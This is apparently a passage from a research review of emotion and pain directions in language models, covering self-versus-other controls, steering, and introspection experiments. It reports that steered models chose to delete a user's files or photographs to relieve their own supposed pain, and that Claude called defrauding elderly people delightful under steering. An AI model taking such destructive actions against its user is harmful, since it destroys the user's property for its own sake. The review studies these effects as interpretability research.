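They first repeated the analysis with static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector based on the words that tend to occur near it. Averaging those vectors over a sentence was enough to separate pain from controls with a held-out AUC of 0.84 to 0.88. *World Properties without World Models* found almost the same range, 0.85 to 0.88, so a high AUC for pain against controls is little evidence of anything beyond vocabulary. The embeddings did not match the language models on the self–other comparisons. The gap between harm to the model and the user's suffering was 1.03 in the language models,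 but 0.06, 0.30, 0.16 and −0.44 in the four sets of embeddings. Changing the pain sentences from first to third person lowered the score in all 25 language models, from +0.84 to −0.07 on average. The same change raised the score in two sets of embeddings, barely affected it in one, and clearly lowered it only in the fourth.

Embeddings are a weak control for this question, though, because an average of word vectors ignores word order and can register who does what to whom only through words such as "I" and "you". *World Properties without World Models* describes its embedding results as a lower bound on what word associations can achieve. The control rules out averages of fixed word vectors as the explanation, but not the much richer associations a language model has learned, including which phrases usually go with being the target of an insult.

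The second control dealt with a difference in grammar, since the harmful messages address the model as "you" while suffering users refer to themselves as "I". The researchers wrote 60 kind messages to the model, with praise, compassion and validation, in the same style as the gaslighting ones. These scored −0.03 on average, which is far below harm at +0.43 but 0.32 above neutral conversation. Kind messages therefore produced about two-fifths of the rise over neutral conversation that harmful messages did. Being addressed as "you" may not be the cause, since two of the neutral categories, philosophical musings and creative requests, scored about as high as the kind messages.

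The third control comes closest to changing only the target. The researchers rewrote 60 hostile conversations so that the user aimed the same words at themselves. For example, "You're an idiot. A very polished idiot." became "I'm an idiot. A very polished idiot." Neutral conversations scored −0.36 on the pain direction in this comparison.

| Type of hostility | Aimed at the model | Aimed by users at themselves | Share of the rise above neutral that remains |
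|---|---|---|---|
| Anger and insults | +0.58 | +0.12 | 51% |
| Denial of personhood | +0.70 | +0.19 | 52% |
| Rude critique | +0.25 | −0.15 | 34% |

Scores fell in 22 to 24 of the 25 models, depending on the type. The corresponding drops were only 0.20 to 0.22 for fear and 0.10 to 0.14 for negative emotion. In 19 of the 60 pairs, the rewrite also changed something small besides the target, but excluding those pairs reduced the average drop only from 0.45 to 0.39.

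The target clearly matters, but a third to a half of the response remains when nobody is attacking the model, so the direction must also respond to hostile or self-deprecating language whoever it is about. A user who calls himself an idiot may also seem to be suffering, which could lower the score for reasons unrelated to the model's role.

### The model's pain or the current speaker's

Even a perfect control for wording would not show whose harm the direction represents. In a chat, the model plays the Assistant, which is both the target of the hostile messages and the next speaker. Tagliabue and colleagues acknowledge that reading activations just before the reply cannot by itself separate the model's own pain from the current speaker's pain. In an appendix, they describe several attempts to separate the two, which they call initial explorations.

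In one test, the researchers swapped the roles so that the assistant delivered every line, including the insults and the accounts of suffering, and they measured the activation just before the user's reply. Harm to the next speaker still scored +0.46, and the other speaker's suffering scored −0.52. Because z-scores can hide a change in scale, the researchers also compared the gap in raw projections, which kept 77% of its size in the median model. If the direction were specific to the Assistant character, the swap should have reversed the pattern or at least removed it. The result resembles the one in Claude, where the same emotion direction applied to the Assistant and the user in turn.

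Giving the model another identity made little difference either. The researchers replaced the chat labels with "Speaker 1" and "Speaker 2" and had the second speaker introduce itself as one of nine characters, including the model itself, Marie Curie, a nurse called Maria and a talking teapot. The median raw gap was between 1.00 and 1.12 times the gap without any identity. But the models often failed to stay in character. For Maria, a judge model rated only 28% of the replies from assistant-trained models as clearly in character, and 6% of those from base models, which tended to keep repeating "I am Maria".

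A smaller effect, by contrast, is consistent with the direction partly tracking the speaker's identity. Harms that only an AI can suffer, such as a shutdown, scored about 0.09 lower when the model had a human or object identity, but no lower when it was playing an AI. However, only 16 of the 25 models showed this drop, and the overall gap between harm and suffering is more than ten times as large.

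In the last of these tests, each conversation became an exchange between two characters in a book the user was writing, so the model was no longer the target and played no character. The median gap on the pain direction shrank to 22% of its former size, while the overall spread of scores shrank much less, to between 50% and 58%. The gap also shrank to 3% on the fear direction and to 14% on a random direction, though the latter figure is unreliable because the random direction had only a small gap to begin with. Fiction apparently reduces the difference between the two kinds of conversation on most directions, so the smaller gap on the pain direction may not mean that this direction depends on the model being the target.

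The results best fit a direction for whoever is about to speak. They fit a direction for whoever the last message addressed nearly as well, because in a two-person conversation that is the same participant. A conversation in which one speaker insults another and a third replies would distinguish between these two interpretations.

### Does the direction only mark the topic of pain?

In 2026 a developer working under the name maxvision released a version of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model, with the pain direction removed from its weights. The developer argued that the direction signals the topic of pain and has no self-directed part. According to Ferrara, who tested the argument in November 2026, the developer reports that pain gives almost the same direction in the first person as in the third, and that insulting the model produces no response along it. Ferrara mainly studied whether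 models can report a pain direction that researchers add to their activations. The models failed to do so, which would have been unremarkable if the direction had signaled only the topic of pain.

For the first claim, Ferrara built one direction from Tagliabue and colleagues' first-person sentences and another from the third-person versions. He then measured how far each kind of pain sentence projected along the first-person direction, relative to controls in the same grammatical person.

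| Model | Cosine between the two directions | AUC for third-person pain on the first-person direction | Projection of first-person pain | Projection of third-person pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.73 | 0.97 | 6.0 | 2.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.67 | 0.93 | 34.5 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.63 | 0.96 | 115.6 | 61.3 |

Ferrara trained small classifiers on one perspective and tested them on the other, and they did equally well, with an AUC of 0.93 to 1.00. He concludes that most, but not all, of the direction is shared pain content.

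Part of the difference could come from the pronoun, since "I" and "she" change the activation in any sentence. Ferrara used the control sentences to measure this effect. The direction separated first-person from third-person controls with an AUC of 0.58 to 0.63, barely better than chance, and first-person from third-person pain sentences with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.86. If the scores are roughly normal, the pronoun shifts the scores of control sentences by 0.3 to 0.5 standard deviations and those of pain sentences by 1.2 to 1.5. In the sum from the first section, the smaller shift comes from the bearer term g(b), and the rest of the larger shift must come from the binding term m, which is specific to pain in a particular bearer.

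When Ferrara rebuilt the direction at each layer, first-person pain projected further than third-person pain at all but one layer in each of the two smaller models and at 62 of 64 layers in the largest. The results of Tagliabue and colleagues in 25 models suggest about the same ratio. Their z-scores were computed relative to the first-person sentences, half of which were pain and half controls, so an average of +0.84 for pain implies an average of −0.84 for the controls. Third-person pain scored −0.07, a little under halfway from the controls to first-person pain.

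Ferrara argues that a topic signal would not weight the same pain by who has it. This is a fair argument against the claim that the two directions coincide, but the twofold difference arises partly because both kinds of pain are measured along the first-person direction. Any direction built from first-person sentences will fit first-person sentences best. The cosine between the two directions is 0.67, so even if third-person pain shifted activations as far along its own direction as first-person pain does, it would project only 67% as far on the first-person one. The observed figure for Qwen2.5-7B is 50%, so its third-person shift is about three-quarters as long as its first-person shift (0.50/0.67), ignoring the effects of denoising.

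The choice of direction matters to this comparison. By the same arithmetic, first-person pain in Qwen2.5-7B would project only about 0.9 times as far as third-person pain along the third-person direction. The expected ratio is about 1.1 in Llama and 0.75 in Qwen2.5-32B. These are estimates, because Ferrara reports projections along the first-person direction only. Measurements that matched them would confirm that the directions differ, but would not support the idea that pain representations generally favour the self.

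The cosine of 0.67 can be compared with the cosine between the pain directions from the rigid and the free-form sentences, which averaged 0.61 across the 25 models. Replacing all the sentences turned the direction by about 52 degrees, while a cosine of 0.67 corresponds to 48 degrees. A 48-degree turn is a large effect for a change of person, since the matched sentences share most of their words.

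The choice of baseline could explain some of the disagreement with the release. The cosine between the rigid and free-form directions rose from 0.60 to 0.92 when both used a common neutral baseline. First- and third-person directions might also nearly coincide if a researcher subtracted only neutral text, because both would then contain the general unpleasantness that the pain controls remove. Ferrara's cosines are evidence against the general claim, but he did not test Qwen3.5-4B, so they don't show whether the claim holds in that model.

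### How transfer can be nearly perfect at a cosine of 0.67

An AUC of 0.97 is consistent with a cosine of around 0.7 between the two perspectives' directions, so it does not show that they use the same direction. This can be seen by writing the AUC as a function of the cosine.

By the rule in the first section, when activations are normally distributed with equal variance in every direction, a probe from one perspective keeps only a fraction c of the separation d′ in the other, where c is the cosine between the two directions. This is because the probe picks up less of the shift while the noise along it stays the same.

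To turn this into an AUC, take the score of a random pain sentence minus the score of a random control. In units of the noise, this difference has mean c·d′ and standard deviation √2, because the noise in both scores contributes. It is therefore positive with probability

AUC = Φ(c·d′/√2)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. With d′ = 4, this gives:

| Cosine | Angle | Separation left, in standard deviations | AUC |
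|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 4.0 | 0.998 |
| 0.73 | 43° | 2.9 | 0.98 |
| 0.67 | 48° | 2.7 | 0.97 |
| 0.63 | 51° | 2.5 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 60° | 2.0 | 0.92 |
| 0.2 | 78° | 0.8 | 0.71 |
| 0 | 90° | 0 | 0.50 |

Turning the probe by 48 degrees reduces the separation by a third but lowers the AUC by less than three points. The AUC hardly changes because it depends only on the order of the scores, and at the original separation of four standard deviations, almost no control scores higher than a pain sentence. If the original separation were only 1.5 standard deviations, the same turn would lower the AUC from 0.86 to 0.76, so a harder task makes a difference in direction easier to see in the AUC.

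A d′ of 4 is realistic for these pain sentences. If third-person pain projects half as far as first-person pain, with the same spread, its d′ is 2 and its AUC is 0.92, slightly below the lowest of Ferrara's three values. The formula is only a guide because real activations vary more in some directions than in others. A trained classifier can also learn to avoid the noisiest directions and so transfer better than the cosine would suggest.

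High transfer accuracy therefore cannot show that the self and other directions are identical, and at a large enough separation it doesn't even show that they are close. The cosine and the relative size of the projections distinguish between the hypotheses much better and need no extra data. In Ferrara's three models, they favour a shared direction with a sizeable part that depends on who is in pain.

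### The same insult with three different targets

To test the release's other claim, about insults, Ferrara took 20 insults and threats, such as "You are weak, and I will keep hurting you because I can", and put each into three messages. The user says it to the assistant in the first, plans to say it to a coworker named Daniel in the second, and reports in the third that their partner said it to them that morning. For each target, he subtracted the average score of 20 harmless questions in the same frame, such as how to store fresh basil, and divided the result by the standard deviation of the questions' scores. Using the same insults and threats for every target removes the difference between hostility and grief that complicates the 420 conversations.

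At the extraction layer, insults aimed at the assistant scored 4.4 standard deviations above harmless questions in Llama, 9.7 in Qwen2.5-7B and 4.1 in Qwen2.5-32B. The same sentences scored higher when the target was the coworker (by 4.1, 15.1 and 0.9 standard deviations, respectively) or the user (by 2.2, 6.1 and 2.5). Judging by these scores, the direction responds to hostility in general, and least when the model is the target.

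The extraction layers are close to the end of each network, however. Tagliabue told Ferrara that his team had read their own comparison in the middle layers, so Ferrara rebuilt the direction at every layer and repeated the test. The order of the targets turned out to depend on depth:

| Model | Layers where harm to the assistant scores highest | At the middle layer named by Tagliabue |
|---|---|---|
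| Llama-3.1-8B | 3 of 32 | Layer 12: tied with the coworker, above the user |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 of 28, all at layer 8 or earlier | Layer 8: above both |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 15 of 64, eleven of them between layers 8 and 19 | Layer 32: tied with the coworker, above the user |

Harm to the coworker or the user scored higher than harm to the assistant in most layers past the middle of each network, and at the last layer in all three models. Ferrara did not correct the intervals for the number of layers he tested, so three layers out of 32 are weak evidence that harm to the assistant scores higher at any depth in Llama. The cluster in the early layers of Qwen2.5-32B is harder to attribute to chance.

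The large differences at the late layers are also hard to interpret, because each frame's scores are scaled by the spread of its own harmless questions. A frame that makes those questions look more alike inflates the score of the insults. The coworker score in Qwen2.5-7B is nearly 25 standard deviations, which may reflect a narrow spread as much as a strong response. Raw projections for the three frames would settle this.

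The test contradicts the claim that insults to the model do not register, at least in these three models. It also limits Tagliabue and colleagues' conclusion that their direction responds to harm aimed at the model but not to suffering observed in the user. Users whose partners have insulted them have also been hurt, and at the middle layer of Qwen2.5-7B their messages scored 4.64 standard deviations above harmless questions, compared with 5.85 for insults to the assistant. A good part of the original gap between harm and suffering probably came from the difference between hostile language and talk of illness and loss. The rest depends on who is insulted, and its size varies with the layer and the wording.

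### Why these cosines are compatible with orthogonal speaker directions

The cosines between first- and third-person pain directions were 0.63 to 0.73, while Claude's emotion directions for the current speaker and the other speaker were nearly orthogonal. The models and methods differ, but the results differ mainly because the two comparisons vary different things. In the pain sentences, a single narrator describes either their own pain or someone else's, and only the grammatical person changes. The person in pain is never a conversation partner. The Claude dialogues compare the emotions of two participants, the one whose turn it is and the one listening. The "she" of a third-person pain sentence is more like a friend whom a speaker mentions, and in Claude such a friend's calm showed up on the ordinary, story-based emotion direction.

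The data of Tagliabue and colleagues contain both contrasts. The same pain direction separates third-person pain sentences from controls with an AUC of 0.91 to 0.98, but when a user describes their own suffering and the model is about to reply, it scores no higher than in neutral conversation. The user's pain is grammatically first-person, so the score should be high if the direction tracked the pronoun. The low score is consistent with a direction that represents the pain of whoever speaks next.

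Tagliabue and colleagues measured only the last token of each conversation, so the low score could also have come from the choice of baseline or from the concerned reply the model was preparing. Measuring the tokens in the user's message would help show which explanation is right. If the direction represents the current speaker's pain, the score should be high while the user describes the kidney stone and drop when the Assistant's turn begins.

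## Steering with one perspective's direction and measuring the other

Cross-steering adds a direction from one perspective to the model's activations and measures the effect on the other perspective. It can show whether a model uses the same direction to voice its own fear and to judge someone else's. The comparisons so far can't show this because they only read emotions from activations, without changing them.

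### The four-way design

The full design has two directions and two readouts. The self-expression direction could be the model's activations on replies in which the Assistant is afraid, minus its activations on replies that show other emotions. The attribution direction could be the activations just before the model names the fear of someone in a text, minus those just before it names other emotions. The self readout is the answer to "How do you feel?", and the other readout is the answer to "How does the writer of this passage feel?" The passage should leave the writer's emotion open, because steering can hardly add fear to a text that is already terrifying.

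Pairing each direction with each readout gives four effects. The two matched effects, such as the effect of the self-expression direction on the self readout, show how far steering can move each answer. The two crossed effects, where the direction comes from one perspective and the readout from the other, test whether the directions transfer.

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have measured all four combinations of steering direction and measured perspective for an emotion. Most steering studies cover only self-expression or only attribution. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, built directions from words that people associate with an emotion and used them to change the tone of a model's own output. For attribution, Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, trained a module that changes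 which emotion a model detects in a text while preserving the text's meaning. *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?* (2026) steers emotion features to change how models infer the emotion in a text. The models and directions differ too much to combine these results into one comparison.

### Dose, layer and controls

Steering too weakly has no effect, while steering too strongly can make the model stop addressing the question. Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude to describe what it is like to help someone defraud elderly people. With the "blissful" direction at strength 0.3, Claude called this a delightful activity. At 0.5, it no longer mentioned fraud and wrote only about spreading happiness. When the model is asked to judge another person's emotion from a passage, steering that strongly could make it ignore the passage. Researchers therefore need to test several strengths and check that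 the model can still answer factual questions about the passage.

The best layer for reading an emotion may be a poor one for steering. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) studied three models that process text, sound and images. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, probes worked best at the last of 28 layers. Adding a joy direction there raised a separate classifier's probability that the output was joyful by only 0.02, the same as adding a random direction. Adding it at four layers between 10 and 22 raised the probability by 0.55. The paper describes this as a 26-fold gap, but it compares one layer with four. Layer 18 alone gave an increase of 0.15, with a confidence interval that just included zero. Steering at the last layer does little because no later layer remains to process what was added. Similarly, in Claude, projections onto the "blissful" and "hostile" directions predicted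 the model's preferences about equally well across layers, but steering had a strong effect only in the middle ones.

In cross-steering, researchers could mistake the effect of a badly chosen layer for a difference between self and other. To avoid this, they can use separate test items to choose the layer with the strongest matched effects (steering and measuring the same perspective), then measure the crossed effects at that layer. If the best layer differs between the two perspectives, researchers should measure all four effects at both layers.

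Random directions are a necessary control because steering with them can also have large effects. Ferrara gave Qwen2.5-7B a choice between a button that supposedly relieved the model's pain but deleted all the user's files and a button that did nothing. The model chose to delete the files in 3.5% of trials without steering, 48.0% with the pain direction, and 35.6% with a random direction of the same length, so most of the increase was not specific to the pain direction.

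Two vectors of equal length can disrupt the output by different amounts, so matching the length isn't always enough. In his main experiments, Ferrara rescaled the random directions until they changed the model's next-token probabilities as much as the pain direction did. He measured the change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which quantifies how different two probability distributions are, and matched it to within 3%.

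Another control is to steer with a direction for a different emotion, such as anger. If this produces reports of fear nearly as often as steering with a fear direction does, the fear direction's effect is mostly general unpleasantness.

Asking a question can also change the state being measured. In *Don't Ask* (2026), asking models to rate their own state moved the probe score for that state by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and unrelated questions moved it about as much. Steering still changed the ratings in the expected direction in 25 of 32 combinations of model and concept, so numerical self-reports can measure the effect of steering as long as the unsteered baseline uses the same question.

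### Turning four effects into a transfer ratio

Suppose that researchers measure how much each direction raises the log-odds of the answer "afraid", with these invented results:

| Direction added | "How do you feel?" | "How does the writer feel?" |
|---|---|---|
| Fear, from self-expression | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Fear, from attribution | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Random, matched for disruption | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Anger, average of both perspectives | 0.5 | 1.1 |

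Subtracting the random effect leaves 2.0 and 1.2 for the self-expression direction, and 0.4 and 1.5 for the attribution direction. Write E(d, r) for the remaining effect of direction d on readout r. The transfer ratio divides each crossed effect by the matched effect on the same question:

T(self→other) = E(self, other) / E(other, other) = 1.2/1.5 = 0.8

T(other→self) = E(other, self) / E(self, self) = 0.4/2.0 = 0.2

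Dividing within a column matters because one question may be easier to influence than the other. Dividing 1.2 by 2.0 would mix that difference with transfer.

The two ratios seem to disagree, since 0.8 suggests a nearly shared direction and 0.2 nearly separate ones. They would also come out this way if the self-expression direction were simply twice as potent as the attribution direction on any question. That inflates the first ratio and deflates the second by the same factor, so their geometric mean is unaffected:

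T = √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4

Subtracting the anger effect instead of the random one leaves 1.8 and 0.6 in the first row and 0.2 and 0.9 in the second, which lowers T to about 0.27. In this example, some of the apparent transfer of fear was general unpleasantness.

T should be near 1 if both perspectives use one direction, and near 0 if they use unrelated ones. If the directions have a shared part s and a bearer-dependent part m, T depends on which part the readout responds to. For example, if the two directions have length 1 and a cosine of 0.25, and the other readout responds to the whole attribution direction, the self-expression direction has a quarter of the attribution direction's effect, so T(self→other) is 0.25. If the readout responds only to s, which both directions contain equally, T(self→other) is 1. The first section's prediction that steering would transfer more weakly between partly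 shared directions therefore holds only if the readout also responds to m.

The second possibility is realistic. Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, compared emotion directions from written stories with directions from photographs of faces. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the two kinds had cosines of only about 0.25. The researchers added each kind at the tokens that carry the image while the model identified the emotion in a face, and measured the change in the log-probability of the added emotion:

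| Set of photographs | Direction from faces | Direction from stories | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AffectNet | 4.96 | 4.77 | 0.96 |
| RAF-DB | 5.34 | 6.07 | 1.14 |

Random directions had an effect of no more than about 0.3. The story directions worked as well as the face directions, despite their low cosine similarity. Saturation may partly explain this, because it pushes ratios towards 1. On AffectNet, a fivefold increase in dose only tripled the effect of the face directions, from 1.66 to 4.96.

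This is one of the closest existing results to cross-steering for emotion, because a direction from one source changes how the model reads another person's feelings. But the direction came from stories rather than the model's own emotional replies, so the experiment tests transfer from text to images, not from self to other. It still shows that nearly orthogonal directions, such as those for the present speaker and the other speaker in Claude, could have the same effect on an answer, and only steering can settle whether they do.

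### One set of directions, two questions

Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude with the same story-based directions while asking about its own feelings and someone else's. In one test, the user asked "How does he feel?", without saying who "he" was, and the researchers started Claude's answer with "He feels". In the other, the user asked "How do you feel?" and the researchers started the answer with "I feel". At strength 0.5, each direction reliably made the matching emotion word more likely in both answers.

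The continuations differed more. Claude invented fitting scenes for the unknown man. He had clenched fists and bared teeth under the "angry" direction, and sat on the floor of an empty room under "sad". Claude was much more guarded about itself. Under the "angry" direction, it wrote that it was functioning properly and did not know whether it had feelings. Some of the other directions affected its tone. For example, "nervous" produced a reply about thoughts coming in rapid succession.

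The same directions influence both self-expression and attribution, as expected if the two share a direction. But the story-based directions also promote emotion words directly. When the researchers converted the "afraid" direction into token probabilities, the most probable tokens included "panic" and "terror". Such words can follow "feels" whoever the sentence is about, so steering could make them more likely in either case. Lettered answer options in shuffled order would be a better readout, since a direction that promotes the word "afraid" should not particularly promote the letter C.

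### Steering Claude's reply to a greeting

The present-speaker and other-speaker directions from the two-speaker dialogues allow a sharper test because they come from the same conversations and differ in whose emotion they represent. Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude the message "Hi, Claude." and steered up to 50 tokens of its reply. For each of 12 emotions, they used two directions taken from the Assistant's tokens, one for the Assistant's own emotion and one for the Human's.

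Steering with the present-speaker directions generally made Claude voice the emotion. With "afraid", it wrote that it didn't know what to do and begged for help. With "desperate", it said it had to get to a sick son at school. Steering with the other-speaker directions often made Claude respond as if the user had the emotion. For each other-speaker direction, the table lists the closest present-speaker directions and their cosine similarities, alongside some of these replies.

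| Emotion of the other speaker | Closest present-speaker directions | Claude's reply when steered |
|---|---|---|
| Afraid | valiant 0.268, paranoid 0.251 | Tells the user they are safe |
| Angry | sorry 0.355, guilty 0.338, docile 0.332 | Apologizes to an upset user |
| Nervous | impatient 0.331, grumpy 0.315 | Tells the user not to worry and offers help |
| Proud | amazed 0.293, surprised 0.293, thankful 0.271 | Asks how an interview went and remarks that the user seems to be doing well |
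| Loving | grief-stricken 0.297, heartbroken 0.261 | Expresses gratitude to a woman it misses |
| Happy | astonished 0.304, disgusted 0.291 | Is thrilled to help |

Claude may apologize when steered with the other-speaker direction for anger simply because this also adds about a third as much of the present-speaker direction for "sorry". The result for "loving" fits this explanation too, but the result for "nervous" does not. The present-speaker directions closest to the other-speaker direction for "nervous" are all for forms of impatience, irritation or weariness, yet Claude was reassuring. A better explanation in that case is that the direction carried information about the user, which later layers used to produce a suitable response.

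The reactions also don't simply copy the user's emotion. The negative relation for arousal, described earlier, seems to reflect calm reactions to agitated users. Valence shows no overall relation, but individual reactions differ in whether they match the user's valence. "Amused" goes with other pleasant emotions, while "loving" goes with grief.

This evidence is suggestive but limited. The published examples have one reply per direction, with no scores and no random directions for comparison. Of the 12 other-speaker replies, those for fear, anger, nervousness and sadness clearly treat the user as having the emotion, and the one for pride does so more loosely. Others make little sense. In the "surprised" reply, Claude spoke as a chauffeur at a luxury car dealership, and the "calm" reply was excited gossip about two people who claim to be just friends. Some present-speaker replies were garbled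 too, so the steering strength was probably close to the level that makes text incoherent.

Where the replies are clear, steering with the direction for a user's emotion has little effect on the emotion Claude expresses as its own. The direction for a frightened user did not make Claude voice fear. The researchers did not ask Claude how the user felt, so the only evidence of the emotion it attributed to the user is indirect, from its apologies and reassurance.

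In the two experiments, the story-based directions resembled the present-speaker ones and changed what Claude wrote about an absent "he". A present-speaker direction for fear should therefore transfer well to the question "How does the writer of this passage feel?", where the writer is a third party, and poorly to "How do I feel?" from the user. A study that uses only one of these questions could conclude that self and other share a direction or that they don't, depending on which question it uses.

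### Pain reports about the self and about a neutral passage

Ferrara came closer to a controlled comparison, although he was studying introspection. He took the pain direction from first-person sentences, added it while models answered neutral tasks, and asked the models whether anything in them had changed. In the sustained condition, he kept adding it while the model read the question and wrote its report. In the external condition, he steered the same way but asked the model to judge the emotional tone of a neutral passage, which he told it someone else had written. In both conditions, the model chose from the same five options: pain, sadness, fear, a non-emotional push and nothing.

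This is half of the four-way design, with one direction and both readouts. The low and high doses were 0.6 and 1.5 times the typical length of an activation, and the low dose was close to the one in the original pain study. Two of the models also had an adapter, a small set of extra weights, that reduced their trained tendency to deny having feelings.

| Model | Names pain in itself, low dose | Names pain in itself, high dose | Names pain in the passage, high dose |
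|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0% | 37.8% | 38.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0% | 1.1% | 5.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with adapter | 1.9% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.0% | 2.2% | 6.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B with adapter | 0.0% | 3.9% | 5.0% |

Llama's two rates at the high dose are almost identical. Ferrara attributes this to leakage, meaning that steering pushes pain into whatever the model writes, rather than to perfect transfer, in which one pain direction serves both judgments. The outputs support this reading. Qwen2.5-7B wrote that it was worthless and alone when asked how it felt, and it wrote much the same thing when asked about a neutral passage describing a kitchen table. Between 65% and 100% of the high-dose self-reports contained no usable option, so a second model had to classify them.

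Both explanations predict equal rates, so equal rates cannot distinguish them. Ferrara used the external condition as a baseline, so pain reports would count as introspection only if their rate exceeded it. That suits his question, but a direction that served both perspectives would raise both rates equally, and subtracting the baseline would cancel the effect. The comparison was also imprecise, with a 95% interval for Llama's difference running from about 11 points below zero to 10 above.

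Distinguishing leakage from a shared direction requires a second person to whom the model could attribute the emotion. Suppose a passage describes Anna and Ben without saying how either feels. Researchers could add the fear direction only at the tokens about Ben, then ask the model to rate each person's fear. If the model uses the direction to represent a particular person's fear, Ben's rating should rise more than Anna's. If the direction only makes fearful answers more likely, both ratings should rise about equally.

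Ferrara's results for sadness and fear were less uniform. Five model versions, two emotions and two doses gave 20 comparisons. In six of them, the steered model named the emotion more often in itself than in the neutral passage, by 2 to 30 percentage points. The largest gap was for fear in Qwen2.5-7B at the high dose, where the model named fear in itself 37.2% of the time and in the passage 7.5% of the time. In two other comparisons, the steered model named the emotion more often in the passage.

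The two questions were not equally open, so the six cases may not show that the direction favours the self. The neutral passage gives the model evidence that its author is calm, but nothing in the question about the model's own state rules out fear. Steering could therefore move the self-report more easily even if the direction had nothing to do with the self. An ambiguous passage would make the comparison fairer. So would the missing half of the design, which is to steer with a direction from third-person fear. If that direction produced the same excess in self-reports, the excess would come from the questions.

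### Why a readable state may go unreported

At the low dose, the models almost never named pain in themselves, and Qwen2.5-32B always reported no change. A transfer ratio is useless here because its denominator, the matched effect, is about zero.

The pain direction was still present just before the models answered. In the version of the experiment where the report's own tokens were not steered, Ferrara placed a probe at the last token before the report. The probe distinguished pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy. This result does not explain why the models did not report that information.

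A probe can detect a direction that has no effect on the model's answer. In a simplified last layer, the model scores each possible answer by taking the dot product of the activation h and a fixed vector u for that answer. Adding αv to h changes the score by αu·v, so if v is at right angles to u, the score does not change however large α is. A probe learns its own vector, which can be v. Ferrara found something like this in Llama. At the last layer, a probe identified which of seven conditions the model was in with 99.5% accuracy. But steering with the pain direction changed the log-probability of the answer "pain" by only −0.01, while the directions for joy and the ocean raised the log-probabilities of their own answers by 1.06 and 2.22.

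Training can build the missing connection between an added emotion and the model's report of it. Ferrara trained small adapters on 80 tasks in which the text was identical whether or not he had steered the model, so only the activations could reveal the answer. With the adapters, the model correctly named the added emotion on all 40 held-out tasks. The learned ability was narrow, though. After training on six directions that included pain but not sadness, Qwen2.5-7B reported added sadness as pain every time.

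The pain direction also had an effect in the models that didn't report it. In another button test, Qwen2.5-32B could either delete the user's photographs or turn on a desk lamp. It deleted the photographs in 80.2% of trials with the pain direction and 29.2% with the sadness direction. Cross-steering studies could use such choices as a second measure of self-expression. To measure attribution to others, they could ask the model which button a character in a story will press.

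### A third-person control for injected thoughts

Work on introspection shows that the wording of the two questions can easily create or hide a difference between self and other. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) told two large models that a researcher might inject a thought into them, then added a direction for one of 821 concepts, such as bread. Qwen3-235B answered that it detected a thought in up to 53.9% of coherent trials, depending on the layer, and in none of the 30 trials without steering.

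In the third-person control, the steered model read a conversation between a researcher and another model and was asked whether that other model had received a thought. The steered model had no evidence either way. At many layers it still answered "yes" as often as it did about itself, so its first-person answers at those layers probably reflect a bias towards "yes" in this kind of prompt.

At some early layers, the model said yes much more often about itself. In an earlier version of the paper, Lederman and Mahowald took this gap as evidence of direct access to its own state. They lost confidence in that reading after further tests showed that prompt length caused much of the gap. The third-person prompt was much longer, and first-person prompts of similar length also got few yes answers. A short third-person prompt got far more than the long one, though often still fewer than the short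 first-person prompt.

Even at layers where the self question did best, the steered model accepted strange claims. At layer 30 and the highest dose, it agreed in 29% of trials that it could feel hands and in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. A cross-steering study therefore needs self and other questions of the same length and format, plus a question whose answer is clearly no.

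The steering test also needs answers that name the emotion. When Qwen detected a thought but named the wrong concept, it guessed "apple" 74.8% of the time. The models could apparently detect something unusual without identifying it, so a report of a strange feeling after steering with a fear direction is weak evidence about fear.

### A preference direction that works across personas

Outside emotion, a direction from one character can steer others very effectively. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, trained a probe on Gemma-3-27B to predict which tasks the model prefers when it acts as its usual Assistant. They offered the model pairs of tasks, adding the probe's direction at the tokens of one task and subtracting it at the tokens of the other. Across the range of doses, the probability that the Assistant chose the task with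 the added direction went from about 0.01 to 0.99. A random direction had no effect.

The same direction also worked when prompts gave the model six other personas, one of them evil. On average, the probability went from about 0.05 to 0.95, and the change ranged from 0.81 to 0.96 across personas. The evil persona's preferences correlated at −0.15 with the Assistant's, but the Assistant's probe, applied to activations from the evil persona, predicted that persona's preferences with a correlation of +0.24, so steering did not simply give the personas the Assistant's preferences. In open-ended conversation, adding the direction appeared to make the evil persona more evil and a contrarian one more contrarian.

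This transfer looks more complete in probabilities than in log-odds. The average swing in probability is 0.90 for the six personas and 0.98 for the Assistant, a ratio of 0.92. But probabilities near 0 and 1 can't move much further. In log-odds, going from 0.01 to 0.99 is a change of 9.2 and going from 0.05 to 0.95 is a change of 5.9, so the ratio is about 0.64. Gilg and colleagues also found that each probe was somewhat biased towards the persona it came from. Comparing the Assistant's direction with each persona's own direction would give a proper transfer ratio.

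The personas are different characters, but each makes its own choice, so each counts as the present speaker. The result parallels the present-speaker directions in Claude, which applied to the Assistant or the user, whichever was speaking, but it does not show that the model uses the direction to represent someone else's preferences. To test that, researchers could keep the model in its Assistant role, ask it which of two tasks an evil character would choose, and add the same direction to one of the tasks.

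## Activation patching between self and other prompts

Activation patching copies a model's activations on one text into its run on another, so those activations determine the size of the change, whereas in steering the researcher chooses how much of a direction to add.

### Source, target and patched runs

The technique has several other names, including causal tracing and interchange intervention, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) note in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. *PatchLens* (2026), which explains such methods to non-experts, uses an example about landmarks:

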